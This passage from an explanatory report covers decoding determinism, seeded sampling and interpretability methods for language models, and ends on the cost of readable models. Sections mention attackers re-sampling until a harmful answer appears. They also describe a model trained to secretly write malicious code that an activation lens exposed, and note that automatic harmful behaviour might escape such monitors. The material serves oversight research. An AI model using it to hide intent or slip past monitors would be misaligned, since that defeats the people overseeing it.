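The capability argument therefore applies to using a single greedy answer. If voting over ten samples makes a model more robust to rewording, voting over ten samples with recorded seeds should too.

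A single evaluation score doesn't show how much a model's answers vary, whether decoding is greedy or sampled. A tester who samples with several seeds can report the average and the spread. Reproducible arithmetic makes the spread easier to interpret, because differences between seeds then come only from sampling, not from server load.

The safety argument is strong whatever one thinks of the experimental numbers. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $q$, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $k$ independent samples is

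$$r_k = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

For $q = 0.01$ and $k = 16$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 15%. A tester who checks only the greedy answer and finds it harmless would record no risk, although chatbot users can ask for new answers as often as they like. Testers can address this by checking many samples, generated the same way the deployed system will generate them. Recording the seeds also lets developers replay a rare harmful answer while they work on a fix.

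Joshi and colleagues object to repeatability itself, warning that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has found it. This is true of greedy decoding, and also of seeded sampling if users can choose the seed. An operator can avoid the problem by drawing a new seed for each request and keeping it in a private log. The attacker then faces the same odds as with unrecorded sampling, though those odds may offer little protection. In one of the paper's case studies, 3 of 16 samples were harmful, so an attacker who kept trying would need about five attempts on average.

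The paper's recommendations are milder than its title, which claims that deterministic inference "kills". They include fixed random seeds for evaluation, and batch-invariant kernels for regression tests, forensic analysis and some kinds of reinforcement learning. An operator could follow all of them while using seeded sampling.

### Greedy decoding when there is only one answer

Many applications can generate only one answer per request, so the relevant comparison is between one greedy answer and one sampled answer. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions each from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. For each of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, it compared greedy accuracy with the average accuracy of six sampled runs.

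Greedy decoding did better than sampling in ten pairs, equally well in one and worse in one. In six pairs it beat the best of the six sampled runs. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH (48.9% against 46.1%), and the only loss was 0.2 points. Most of these gaps are small for a test of 1,000 questions, so the fact that nearly all of them favor greedy decoding is stronger evidence than any single gap.

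This is consistent with the case for voting, because a vote can outweigh the mistakes that single samples sometimes make by following unlikely paths. If these models often had hidden majorities like the one in the three-path example, single samples would tend to beat greedy decoding, so such cases were probably not common enough to dominate the averages.

Zhou and colleagues also examined the questions that all six samples got wrong, which made up 5% to 44% of each test. Greedy decoding solved 0% to 9% of them. Six deterministic runs together solved 10% to 29%, but only one of the six was ordinary greedy decoding. The other five edited the model's internal activations. At layer 26, the team replaced the vector for the last prompt token with one of the following:

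- a vector of zeros;
- a random vector of the same length as the original;
- a random vector of length one;
- the original vector with its entries shuffled;
- the vector from the token that marks the start of the text.

The model then continued from the edited vector with greedy decoding. The recovered questions therefore show what an altered model can do, and the team says they don't show what the unmodified model would achieve in ordinary use.

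The 10% to 29% also doesn't prove that sampling has a special blind spot, because any six new attempts would probably recover some questions. If a model solves a question in 10% of samples, it has a 53% chance of failing six times in a row, and six fresh samples would then have a 47% chance of solving it. A fairer comparison, also in the paper, keeps the total number of runs the same. Replacing one sample with a run that used the average of the prompt's activations reduced the number of unsolved questions by only 1.66 per 1,000 on average, and it helped in eight of the 12 pairs.

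A training pipeline that discards a question as too hard after six failed samples could lose useful material, because the model may still be able to answer the question. For ordinary use, Zhou and colleagues still recommend sampling with a majority vote as the default.

Greedy decoding also did well with a different kind of model. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) tested LLaDA-2.1-mini, which can fill in tokens in an order other than left to right. It measured external perplexity, which is low when another language model can predict the text well. When the model filled in its highest-confidence tokens first, median perplexity was 7.54 for greedy decoding and 7.64 for the best sampling temperature. Above a temperature of about 1.3, the median exceeded 1,000. But predictable text isn't necessarily good, and repetition can also lower perplexity.

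### Repetition in reasoning models

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested write fairly short solutions. Reasoning models write much longer ones, and the usual advice is to avoid greedy decoding with them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that model providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, so that the model explores other lines of reasoning and doesn't get stuck in a loop. It cites 2025 publications from DeepSeek, the Qwen team and OpenAI for this advice, and also mentions conflicting evidence on whether the decoding method affects accuracy.

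In a typical loop, a model reaches a contradiction, starts again and makes the same mistake. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that the two most probable next steps tend to be the same each time the model returns to its starting point. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable step, and low-temperature sampling rarely takes any step other than those two. A higher temperature makes other steps more likely.

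But a higher temperature doesn't remove the cause of looping, which the study attributes to errors in what the model has learned. In one setting, changing the training data was enough to eliminate repetition under greedy decoding, so the current advice may become less important as training improves. An operator who wants to use greedy decoding with a reasoning model should measure how often the model loops on realistic prompts.

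Seeded sampling avoids most of this looping and is still repeatable. The random number generator produces a new number at every step, so a model that returns to the same point in its reasoning can continue differently. If a run still loops, replaying it with the same seed reproduces the loop, which helps with debugging. A server can also restart with the next seed on a fixed list after a set amount of repetition, or follow another fixed rule, and the final answer will still be reproducible.

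Customers of hosted models may not be able to turn sampling off, since many of the services Suzuki tested rejected temperature 0. To get repeatable answers from those services, customers would need the provider to offer both a seed and reproducible logits.

### When unpredictability is useful

Sometimes the purpose of randomness is to prevent an opponent from guessing the next move. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose this player chooses heads with probability $p$, and the opponent knows $p$. The opponent will choose tails if $p$ is above one half and heads if it is below, so the matching player's expected score is

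$$-\,|2p - 1|$$

The best possible result is 0, at $p = 1/2$. A player who follows a fixed rule, such as always choosing heads or alternating between heads and tails, loses every round to an opponent who knows the rule.

If a model has public weights and uses greedy decoding, anyone who knows the prompt can run the model and find its next choice. This predictability would be a weakness in a system that selects shipments for inspection, for example, because a smuggler could check in advance whether a shipment would be selected.

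Seeded sampling works here if the seed stays secret until the choice no longer matters. The operator can then reveal it so that an auditor can repeat every decision. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the seed beforehand (a short code that identifies the seed without revealing it) prevents the operator from switching seeds later. A 32-bit seed is too short because an opponent could try all 4.3 billion possibilities. The operator needs a much longer seed and a generator designed for cryptography, since many ordinary generators produce output that can be predicted from earlier output.

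Sampling alone also doesn't guarantee the right probabilities. A language model that gives "heads" a probability of 70% will choose it 70% of the time, and an opponent who knows this can win more often by choosing tails. For a fair coin toss, it is better to use the random number generator directly.

When there is no opponent, complexity theory gives good reason to think that pseudorandom numbers are as useful as truly random ones. A generator is cryptographically secure if no efficient program can distinguish its output from random bits by more than a negligible margin. Suppose a language model, using a majority vote over its sampled answers, solved 80% of a set of problems with random bits but only 70% with such a generator. Anyone with the answer key could then tell the two sources apart by running the model and checking its score, so the generator would not be secure. A secure generator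 must therefore give almost exactly the same accuracy as random bits. Secure generators are widely believed to exist, but nobody has proved it.

Theorists have also studied whether algorithms need random bits at all. BPP is the class of yes/no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve efficiently with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each input. P is the class that deterministic algorithms can solve efficiently. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that the two classes are equal if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. This condition is widely believed but unproved.

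The proof constructs a generator with seeds so short that a deterministic algorithm can try all of them and take a majority vote. This replaces random bits with many runs, so it doesn't support relying on a single greedy run. The number of runs could be impractically large. The method also works only when most random choices lead to the right answer. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, a vote over all the seeds would give the wrong answer.

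## Explaining an existing model and testing the explanation

Reproducible logits and a recorded seed let an auditor repeat an answer, but they don't show how the model arrived at it. The least disruptive way to find out is to explain the trained model without changing its weights or outputs, which leaves its capability intact. The operator has to pay for the computation behind the explanation and assess how much of the model's behaviour the explanation leaves out.

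### Rewriting activations as a few features

A model's activations are the values it computes on the way to an answer, such as the vector for each token after each layer. Their individual entries are hard to read, possibly because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary:

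$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ is its strength. The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero. The dictionary has several times as many features as $h$ has entries, but only a few should be active for any one token. Training therefore minimises

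$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat h$, and the second penalises active features. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a name, such as "chemical substances".

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength. If a single feature of length one has a true strength of $a$, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE gives 2.5. Top-k SAEs avoid this by keeping only the $k$ strongest features, commonly 32 to 150 according to Barez and colleagues. Another version pools this limit across a whole batch during training. Pooling at inference would make one text's features depend on the other texts in the batch, so this version uses a fixed threshold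 there, for much the same reason that batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition.

An SAE finds one possible dictionary, and others may fit just as well. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although common and clear features tend to recur. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of features almost never activate.

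A feature's name can also be misleading. A feature for "starts with S" may stay inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Someone who inspects only the texts where the first feature is most active will see words that begin with S and miss the exception. This is an interpretability illusion, in which the evidence for an explanation leaves out the cases where the explanation fails.

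### Building an attribution graph

An SAE describes a vector but not how the model computed it. A transcoder describes a computation, usually that of one MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output through a layer of sparse features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\mathrm{out}} - (W_{\mathrm{out}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{out}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}h^{\mathrm{in}} + b_{\mathrm{in}})$$

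In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other on one prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale vectors.
2. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's features. At each layer they add a correction equal to the reconstruction error, so that the replacement matches the original exactly on this prompt.
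3. They hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, which makes the influence of one feature on another's input linear, and calculate it for every pair of active features.
4. They remove weak connections and group similar features until a person can read the graph.

The influence of a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ on a target feature $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} v_{\mathrm{in},t}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, v_{\mathrm{out},s}^{\ell}$$

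Here $v_{\mathrm{out},s}^{\ell}$ is what the source adds at layer $\ell$, the matrix $J_\ell$ carries that addition forward to the target's layer, and $v_{\mathrm{in},t}$ determines how strongly the target responds. If a feature for Texas has strength 2, and each unit of strength raises the input of a feature for Austin by 0.75, the connection has a weight of 1.5.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation possible, but the graph then shows what followed from the model's attention to certain words without showing why it attended to them.

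Cross-layer transcoders are also large. For a model with $L$ layers and vectors of width $d$, and a dictionary $e$ times as wide, Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

$$N = \frac{e\,d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

With 18 layers, a width of 2,048 and $e = 32$, this comes to about 25 billion weights. An ordinary transformer of that shape has only about 0.9 billion weights in its layers, so the transcoders would be 28 times as large as the layers they explain. Training a set of these transcoders for Google's Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours of H100 time. The team only has to train the set once and can then use it to draw graphs for many prompts.

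### What the reconstruction misses

To measure what the features leave out, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activations, let the model continue from there, and see how much worse it predicts text. A common score is the share of loss recovered:

$$R = \frac{L_0 - L_{\mathrm{rec}}}{L_0 - L}$$

Here $L$ is the original model's loss and $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place. $L_0$ is its loss when researchers remove all information from the activations, for example by setting them to zero. If $L$ is 2.0, $L_0$ is 10.0 and $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is 2.4, the score is 95%.

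That figure makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because removing an entire layer's activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Training compute is a more informative measure. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 is a factor of 1.2, which corresponds to a factor of $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ in compute, so the model with the reconstruction inserted predicts text about as well as a model trained with 1/38 of the compute.

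OpenAI published a figure of this kind in 2024. When it passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. That result is two years old and covers one model and one SAE.

The main figure from 2025 instead measures how often the top next token matches the original model's. Barez and colleagues report a match on only about 50% of prompts for an 18-layer transformer with every MLP replaced by a cross-layer transcoder and no corrections added. A different token isn't necessarily worse, so this rate doesn't measure lost capability, and it can't be converted into compute. But the differences accumulate. If each token had an independent 50% chance of matching, two ten-token continuations would be identical about once in a thousand times.

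The corrections in an attribution graph make the replacement model match the original exactly, which hides this loss without explaining it. Each correction is whatever the features failed to capture.

None of this affects users unless the operator serves the readable replacement instead of the original model.

### Five tests of an explanation

A good reconstruction doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, since a different algorithm could produce similar numbers. Researchers have to test the explanation itself. One well-studied mechanism shows how the tests work.

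Given the text "A B C A B", many language models predict C. In a two-layer model with attention but no MLPs, researchers traced this prediction to two attention heads, units that each carry out one attention operation. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. The other, an induction head, uses this information at the second B to find the position that followed the first B, and copies the token there, C.

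**Can a person predict the output from it?** Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as the improvement in people's predictions:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without})$$

The comparison matters because people may predict well without the explanation. If they predict C correctly 90% of the time without it and 92% with it, the explanation adds two percentage points. Even a large gain doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because the lender's false explanation by income would also help people predict refusals.

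To check whether the named part suffices, testers keep the two heads working and disable everything else. One way to disable a component is mean ablation, which *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines as freezing its activation at the average over the training data. If a neuron normally stays close to 5, later layers may rely on that value, and setting it to zero would disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task. Setting it to 5 removes only the information in its variation. But the average can also be a value the neuron never takes in ordinary use, such as 5 for a neuron that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half.

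To test whether the two heads are necessary, testers disable them and leave the rest of the model intact. If the model still predicts C, the explanation may omit another route to that prediction. A part can be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two heads could produce the prediction alone. If the prediction requires both heads, each is necessary but not sufficient.

Necessity tests can understate a component's role because the rest of the model partly compensates for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found this even after the removal of single attention heads, and attributed perhaps 30% of the effect to the rescaling step, which adjusts automatically when one contribution disappears. The tests can also overstate a component's role, since disabling any large part of a network will harm many tasks. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend disabling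 random parts of the same size for comparison and checking whether unrelated behaviours suffer.

An explanation is more credible if it correctly predicts how a model behaves on inputs the researchers hadn't examined. Gao and colleagues traced how a small model, trained so that most of its weights are zero, determines how many brackets to close at the end of a Python list. The model averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model fail to detect that one list was inside another. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary dense models of similar capability.

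Testers can measure how much of a behaviour an explanation covers by counting the share of relevant prompts on which the part of the model named in the explanation has more than a minimum effect. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and it is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once. The unexplained remainder may include the unusual cases that an auditor cares about.

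### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests whether an explanation names the right components, but not whether it correctly describes what they do. Causal scrubbing tests that description. Any explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter at a given point in the network, so researchers swap activations at that point between inputs that differ only in those respects and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

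In the induction example, the explanation implies that the head identifies the right position only by the token before it. Testers can replace the signal used for this match with one from a position that also follows a B in an unrelated text. The explanation passes the test if the model still predicts C. If the prediction changes, something else about the original text mattered.

In an interchange intervention, testers make the opposite kind of swap by inserting an activation from an input where the relevant fact is different. The output should then change as the explanation predicts. A mechanism that passes both checks responds to the factors in the explanation and to no others.

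A vague explanation can score highly in causal scrubbing. For example, the claim that "everything about the text matters" allows no swaps, so it preserves the model's behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

The share of loss recovered can also make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions almost perfectly, with a loss near 0, and gives confident wrong answers when its activations are scrambled, with a loss of 4. An explanation that leaves a loss of 1 has recovered about 75%. But a program that ignores the question and always gives "yes" a probability of 50% has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which counts as recovering about 83%.

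### An explanation that needed two corrections

Even careful work on tiny networks can go wrong. Researchers have trained small networks on the arithmetic of groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined by doing one after another. For instance, the ways of rearranging five cards form a group because doing any two in a row gives the same result as a single rearrangement. The network has to predict that single rearrangement.

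Barez and colleagues describe three successive explanations of the learned algorithm. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained it through representation theory, which represents each operation as a matrix, so that operations can be combined by multiplying their matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that includes them.

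These networks were small, the task had an exact mathematical description, and the researchers could run any experiment they liked. The first explanation still looked right because several explanations can fit the same finite set of observations. There are far more ways to make this kind of error with a language model, whose tasks have no exact mathematical description.

### Reading unspoken steps in a large model

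The most ambitious recent attempt to explain commercial models is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). It looks for the words that a model's activations make it likely to produce, now or later, and doesn't try to reconstruct the whole computation. The "global workspace" in the title is an idea from neuroscience, that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

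The method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ affects the final vectors at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are a readable summary of the activation. The averaging separates the activation's general tendency to make a word more likely from its effect in a single prompt.

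When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

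The team tested whether the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8" by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number.

The team also built a representation of each concept without using the lens, then split each representation into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The table shows how often a swap succeeded.

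| What the team swapped | Naming an item the model had picked (new item in top five) | Two-step questions (new answer on top) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part expressible in lens directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part expressible in lens directions made up 6% to 7% of the variance in the first experiment and 10% to 15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The share of activation variance that the lens captures is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model it explains.

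But much of what the model does bypasses these directions. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was working with a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The team also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

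These results are strong by the standards of the five tests because the interventions changed the original model and many of the changes were specific and predicted in advance. However, nearly a third of the two-step swaps failed even on the better models. The standard lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the words relate to each other. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers it detects almost nothing. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiments because the Claude models are closed, although *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

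### What optimists and sceptics can claim

Optimists can argue that an incomplete explanation is still useful. Researchers have used activations to detect bad behaviour that was deliberately hidden in models and that ordinary tests missed. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result for a model trained to write malicious code. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's responses, even on prompts where its visible behaviour was unremarkable. Reading the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so an operator could use it to select conversations for human review. There is also preliminary evidence that larger cross-layer transcoders reconstruct a model better, so today's 50% agreement may understate what is possible.

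Sceptics reply that most of these tools analyse a substitute for the model. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism missing from a transcoder may still exist in the model, and Gao and colleagues add that circuits built from these substitutes may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstraction. The practical benefits are uncertain too. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, automated auditors did not clearly do better with tools that read a model's internals than by questioning it. Models that route tokens to experts are harder to test, because changing one activation may send later computations to different experts.

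Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of claim. A claim that something is present can be checked on the original model, however flawed the tool that suggested it. If changing "spider" to "ant" reliably changes the model's answer from 8 to 6, that result holds even if the lens misses most of what the model is doing. But a claim that something is absent depends on how much of the model the tool covers, and no current tool comes close to covering all of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore decline to call their lens sufficient for monitoring, since harmful behavior that has become automatic might never appear in it.

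Researchers might be able to change how the lender's model represents an applicant's postcode, see the decision change, and so prove that the postcode affected a refusal. They could not certify that the model had used no other information improperly.

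## Estimating what readability costs in expressiveness

Explanations of an existing model leave part of its computation unexplained, so someone who needs a complete account may prefer to build a model that is readable from the start. Such a model must have a restricted form, which can reduce its expressiveness. Researchers can use theory to estimate this loss before training a model. The estimates range from an exponential penalty to none, mostly because the results are for different tasks and forms of readability.

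### Parity as a tree and as a program

The parity of a string of $n$ bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A decision tree that computes parity must read all $n$ bits on every path, because flipping any unread bit would change the answer. The tree therefore needs $2^n$ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten bits and about a trillion for forty.

A three-line program does the same job: start with 0, flip the value for every 1 in the string, and return the result. A small neural network also suffices. If $s$ is the number of ones and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, then

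$$\mathrm{parity} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots \pm 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-n+1)$$

For $s = 3$ this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Each term takes one neuron, so ten bits need ten neurons.

The tree is large because it repeats the same questions in separate branches. After five bits, all that matters is whether the count so far is odd or even, but the tree already has 32 branches. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies a more general form, the free binary decision diagram, in which branches can merge. A diagram for ten-bit parity needs only 19 questions, one about the first bit and two about each later one.

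Parity is easy to read as a program even though it is unreadable as a tree, so a result about the size of trees does not apply to programs or diagrams. Anyone who claims that a task is too complex for a readable model should specify which language they tried to describe it in.

### More features than dimensions

Parity is a single exact function, whereas a language model has to recognise a huge number of features, such as a person's name or a line of German, most of which are absent from any given text. Superposition takes advantage of this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in networks small enough to analyse completely.

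A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors. For random directions, overlaps average zero and typically have a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 4{,}096$, a common width for a language model's vectors, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

The chance that two random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$, so one can draw roughly $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$ directions before expecting a pair to exceed that limit. With 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 allows about 28,000 directions, and a limit of 0.2 allows about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

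The drawback is interference. Suppose each feature $j$ has strength $x_j$ and direction $v_j$, and a later layer measures feature $i$ by the overlap of the activation vector $h$ with $v_i$:

$$h \cdot v_i = x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, the unwanted sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 40 other features active, the error is about 0.1, which a later layer can filter out. With 1,000 active, it is about 0.5, and the layer will often register an absent feature as present. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning each is rarely active.

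Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. When only the first is active, the hidden value $h$ is 1 and the outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the network recovers both values correctly. When both features are active at full strength, they cancel and the network loses both. If each is active 5% of the time, independently, both are active in 0.25% of cases, whereas a network that ignored the second feature would miss it in 5%.

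Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of a linear network is then roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. Representing a feature reduces the first sum, but any overlap increases the second by at least as much as the network gains. The ReLU changes the balance because it removes negative interference whenever a single feature is active.

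In a network with five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how sparse the features were. When all features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team compares these abrupt transitions to phase changes in physics. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with equally important features and distinguishes three regimes. In the first, the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, so the features need not overlap. In the second, it represents more features than dimensions, so they must overlap, but some are still missing. In the third, all the features are represented and overlap.

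These networks also computed with overlapping features. In one experiment, 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature takes two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were always active, but many features when they were active 0.1% of the time.

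All these experiments used synthetic data with features that the researchers had defined themselves. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks, though the toy networks reproduce one familiar pattern, a mixture of readable and unreadable neurons in the same layer.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network that only stores features can be exponentially smaller than a readable equivalent, because it can use an exponential number of directions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves this, and also proves that a network that computes new features from the stored ones can't be exponentially smaller.

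Their main example is a layer in which each output feature is active exactly when two particular input features are. A simpler one is a permutation, in which the layer only has to pass each input feature to a new position. They show that for either task, a layer that computes $m'$ output features needs at least on the order of

$$m' \log m' \ \text{bits of parameters} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{m' \log m'}\ \text{neurons}$$

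The argument for permutations is simple if the layer must always be correct. There are $m'!$ permutations, and a fixed architecture needs a different set of weights for each, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. A square matrix of 8-bit weights needs about 1,520 rows to hold that many bits, so the layer needs at least that many neurons. Adler and Shavit use a more careful argument to extend the bound to networks that make some errors.

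A layer of $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. Doubling the layer's width can therefore roughly quadruple the number of features, but this growth is far from exponential.

The paper also constructs a network that needs on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, close to the minimum. If the constant factor were 1, a million features would take about 20,000 neurons. Later work, also led by Adler, found one of the construction's techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way, so the technique may be more than a mathematical device.

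Both results assume that the layer's inputs and outputs are in superposition as well as its neurons. An earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, whose inputs and outputs were not in superposition, needed fewer neurons than this lower bound. The upper bound also assumes that only a fixed number of features are active at once. With $v$ features active, the bound grows by a factor of about $v2^v$, so the advantage quickly disappears as more features are active together.

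### What one feature per neuron gives up

The most direct way to make a network readable is to give each feature its own neuron. The million-feature permutation would then need a million neurons. Without that constraint, the theoretical minimum is 1,520, and a rough estimate for the actual construction is 20,000. By these figures, the readable network has at least 50 times as many neurons.

If the readable network stores only its nonzero weights, however, one feature per neuron is almost as compact as possible. Each neuron needs only one nonzero weight, from the input it copies. Recording which of a million inputs that is takes about 20 bits, so the whole layer takes about 20 million bits, close to the 18.5 million that any method needs. In related work on weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues observe that a larger model can represent more with the same number of nonzero weights, because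 the choice of which weights are nonzero also carries information.

Graphics processors are built for dense matrices. The readable layer would have a trillion entries if it were stored as an ordinary table, and nearly all of them would be zero. So the penalty comes from the hardware and the training method, not from any limit on what a readable network can represent. It can still be severe, and Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run.

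Elhage and colleagues reached a similar view from their toy networks, where penalizing hidden activations easily removed superposition but raised the loss. They expected performance to drop substantially in a real network with a fixed number of neurons, but pointed out that the real constraint is computation. If a processor computed only the active neurons, a neuron that serves ten rare features could be split into ten separate neurons with about the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by skipping whole blocks of neurons for each token. The team saw this as a reason to think competitive models without superposition might be possible, but did not claim to have demonstrated it.

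Removing superposition might also make networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors. In the toy networks, this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

### How hard it is to find a short explanation

A model may be too large to read in full even if each of its parts has a meaning, so its users will want short explanations of individual decisions. Complexity theory describes how quickly the computation needed to find these explanations grows with the size of the model.

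Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model that answer yes or no from yes/no inputs: free binary decision diagrams, which include decision trees; perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold; and multi-layer networks. They ask four questions about a decision, which for a loan applicant would be:

- How few answers on the form would have to change to reverse the decision?
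- What is the smallest set of answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? This is the smallest sufficient reason.
- Does a given set of answers guarantee the decision?
- With some answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multi-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
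| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting approvals | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case, and most theorists believe none exists. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is probably harder than NP, because even checking a proposed answer can be difficult.

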